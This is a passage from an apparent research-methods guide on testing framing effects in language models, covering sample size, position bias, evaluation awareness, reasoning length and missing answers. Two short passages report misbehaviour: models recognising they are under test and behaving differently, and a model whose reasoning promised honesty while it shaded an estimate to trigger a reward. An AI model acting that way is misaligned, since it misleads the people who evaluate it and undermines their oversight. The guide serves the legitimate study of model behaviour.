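| 1 | 350 | 13.1 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 12.0 points |
| 10 | 35 | 6.6 points |
| 40 | 10 | 5.3 points |

Ten thousand responses to one scenario are far less useful here than ten responses to each of 40 scenarios. The full experiment would need 4,800 responses (40 × 10 × 12), only slightly more than the single-scenario version.

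The scenarios have to differ in substance, because 40 rewordings of the burst pipe would behave like variants of one template. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) allows for this by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when it estimates uncertainty. A simple analysis would calculate the reduction for each of the 40 scenarios and treat those 40 numbers as the data.

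### No effect, or not enough data

If the gap doesn't fall significantly, the experimenter still can't conclude that the coin toss had no effect. With 350 responses per version in one scenario, the 95% interval for the reduction extends about 10 points on either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of zero would be compatible with a reduction of a third of the original gap.

The experimenter should therefore decide beforehand what size of change is too small to matter. Chandramouli and Gernand used 10 points for the gap itself, but that margin is wide for a change in a 30-point gap. Here are some possible results with a margin of 5 points.

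| Estimated reduction | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 4 to 26 | The gap fell, by an uncertain amount |
| 3 points | 2 to 4 | The gap fell, but by too little to matter |
| 0 points | −3 to 3 | Any change is too small to matter |
| 3 points | −8 to 14 | Not enough data |

Showing that there was no change takes more data than detecting a large one. If the true change is zero in every scenario, the experimenter needs about 4,200 responses per version for an 80% chance that the whole interval falls within 5 points of zero. That is practical when each answer is one letter, especially since only the versions being compared need the extra runs.

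*A Calibrated Instrument* also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. In the framing experiment, the test would run the helpful-speaker versions twice and analyze the second set as though it were a new condition. If the analysis often finds a change, it underestimates the noise.

### Option order

Half the conversations should list the sure plan first and half second. A preference for one position then cancels out in the average, but this can also hide the preference. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models dilemmas with the options in both orders. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 runs under each order. It therefore chose each option 50% of the time, which looks like an even balance but came only from a preference for the letter B.

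A model that always answers B would have no framing gap in any of the twelve versions. A partial preference for a letter is a bigger problem because it could vary between versions. If the coin-toss sentence made a model choose by position in half its runs and left the other half unchanged, a 30-point gap would fall to 15, the same reduction the experiment is designed to detect. For every version, the experimenter should report the share of scenarios in which the model's usual letter stays the same when the plans swap places.

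Position effects also vary with how researchers access a model and whether reasoning is turned on. Opus 4.8 usually gave the same letter under both orders on 61% of dilemmas through a subscription client, on 39% through the developer interface, and on 22% with reasoning turned on. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that reasoning reduces position effects, which were generally worse in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. But in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), asking four small models to explain their reasoning before answering made the bias larger or reversed it.

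*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that telling a model the order is random does not remedy order effects. This is also a reason not to assume that a coin-toss statement will work on frames.

### Recognizing the test and guessing its purpose

A model may behave differently because it recognizes that it is in an experiment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that test prompts and ordinary prompts produced distinguishable internal activity in all six models it examined. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

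If the model recognizes all twelve versions as tests equally often, that might change the size of the gap everywhere, but it would be less likely to create a difference between versions. However, "a coin toss chose the wording" may sound more like an experiment than "a coin toss chose the color of the folder". To check, the experimenter could ask the model in separate conversations how likely each version is to be a test. The experimenter could also add a note about testing to some of the helpful-speaker versions. If the note barely changes the gap there, recognition is a poor explanation for a large fall in the gap when a coin toss chose the wording.

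The prompt can also suggest what the experimenter hopes to find. Lin's example is asking a model to describe how a highly conscientious person would organize their week, which mostly measures whether the model follows instructions. "A coin toss chose the wording, so ignore it" would have the same problem. Such instructions can change a model's answers without changing what it knows. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) studied how models' own values distort their answers. In one task, coding agents graded answers labeled with the names of different AI models, and an instruction to be fair removed the bias in Claude Code's grading but not in Codex's.

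The sample prompts contain no such instruction, but a model may still guess what the coin toss is for. The experimenter could measure this by telling the model in some conversations that the researchers expect the wording to matter, and in others that they expect it not to. If these statements change the gap as much as the coin toss does, compliance could explain the main result.

### Visible reasoning

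Asking a model to explain itself can change its choice. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, most models came closer to maximizing the expected payoff when the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation than when it asked for none. Asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them away again. The main experiment should therefore ask only for the letter of the chosen option, and a second run could test the same versions with reasoning.

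Limits on reasoning length don't always work. Kraishan asked DeepSeek-R1 to think for at most 1,024 tokens, and it exceeded the limit in 79% of calls. GPT-5.1 used almost the same number of tokens whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192. The experimenter should record how much reasoning each version produces, since longer deliberation about Dana's motives might change the gap.

A model's reasoning is also weak evidence of why it chose as it did. Betley and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told it that an estimate of no more than 40 million would trigger a donation to a good cause. In the summary of its reasoning, the model promised an honest answer while lowering its estimate from 54 million to 36 million. A model could similarly write that the coin toss makes the wording irrelevant and still choose according to the frame, so the conclusion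 must rest on the choice rates.

### Ceilings and missing answers

The invented rates lie between 35% and 65%, but a real model may choose the sure plan nearly every time under gain wording. The experimenter can reduce this risk by running a pilot that states both halves of every outcome and adjusting the number of tapes the sure plan saves until the model chooses it about half the time. The two plans don't have to save the same number of tapes on average, as long as the gain and loss versions describe the same outcomes.

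The pilot responses should not serve as the ordinary condition in the main analysis. If the experimenter keeps scenarios because they had large gaps in the pilot, those gaps will tend to be smaller the next time, even without a coin toss. Comparing pilot runs of the ordinary version with new runs of the coin-toss version would make that drop look like attenuation from the coin toss. All twelve versions need fresh runs, in random order and over the same period, in case the developer updates the model.

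If rates are still near 0% or 100%, the sample-size formula above becomes unreliable. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for asking models the same question repeatedly, then recommends simulation. The experimenter chooses plausible rates for each scenario, generates thousands of artificial datasets from them and counts how often the planned analysis detects the effect.

Missing answers can also create a false effect. A model may refuse to choose, or ask for more information, more often when Dana is an opponent. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional stories change the decisions of two reasoning models. DeepSeek R1's decisions seemed to shift by 3.3 points overall, but the shift was zero in every scenario. The model failed to give usable answers more often in some conditions than in others, which changed the mix of scenarios in each average. In the archive experiment,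 the experimenter should count unusable answers in each of the twelve versions and calculate each gap within a scenario before averaging.
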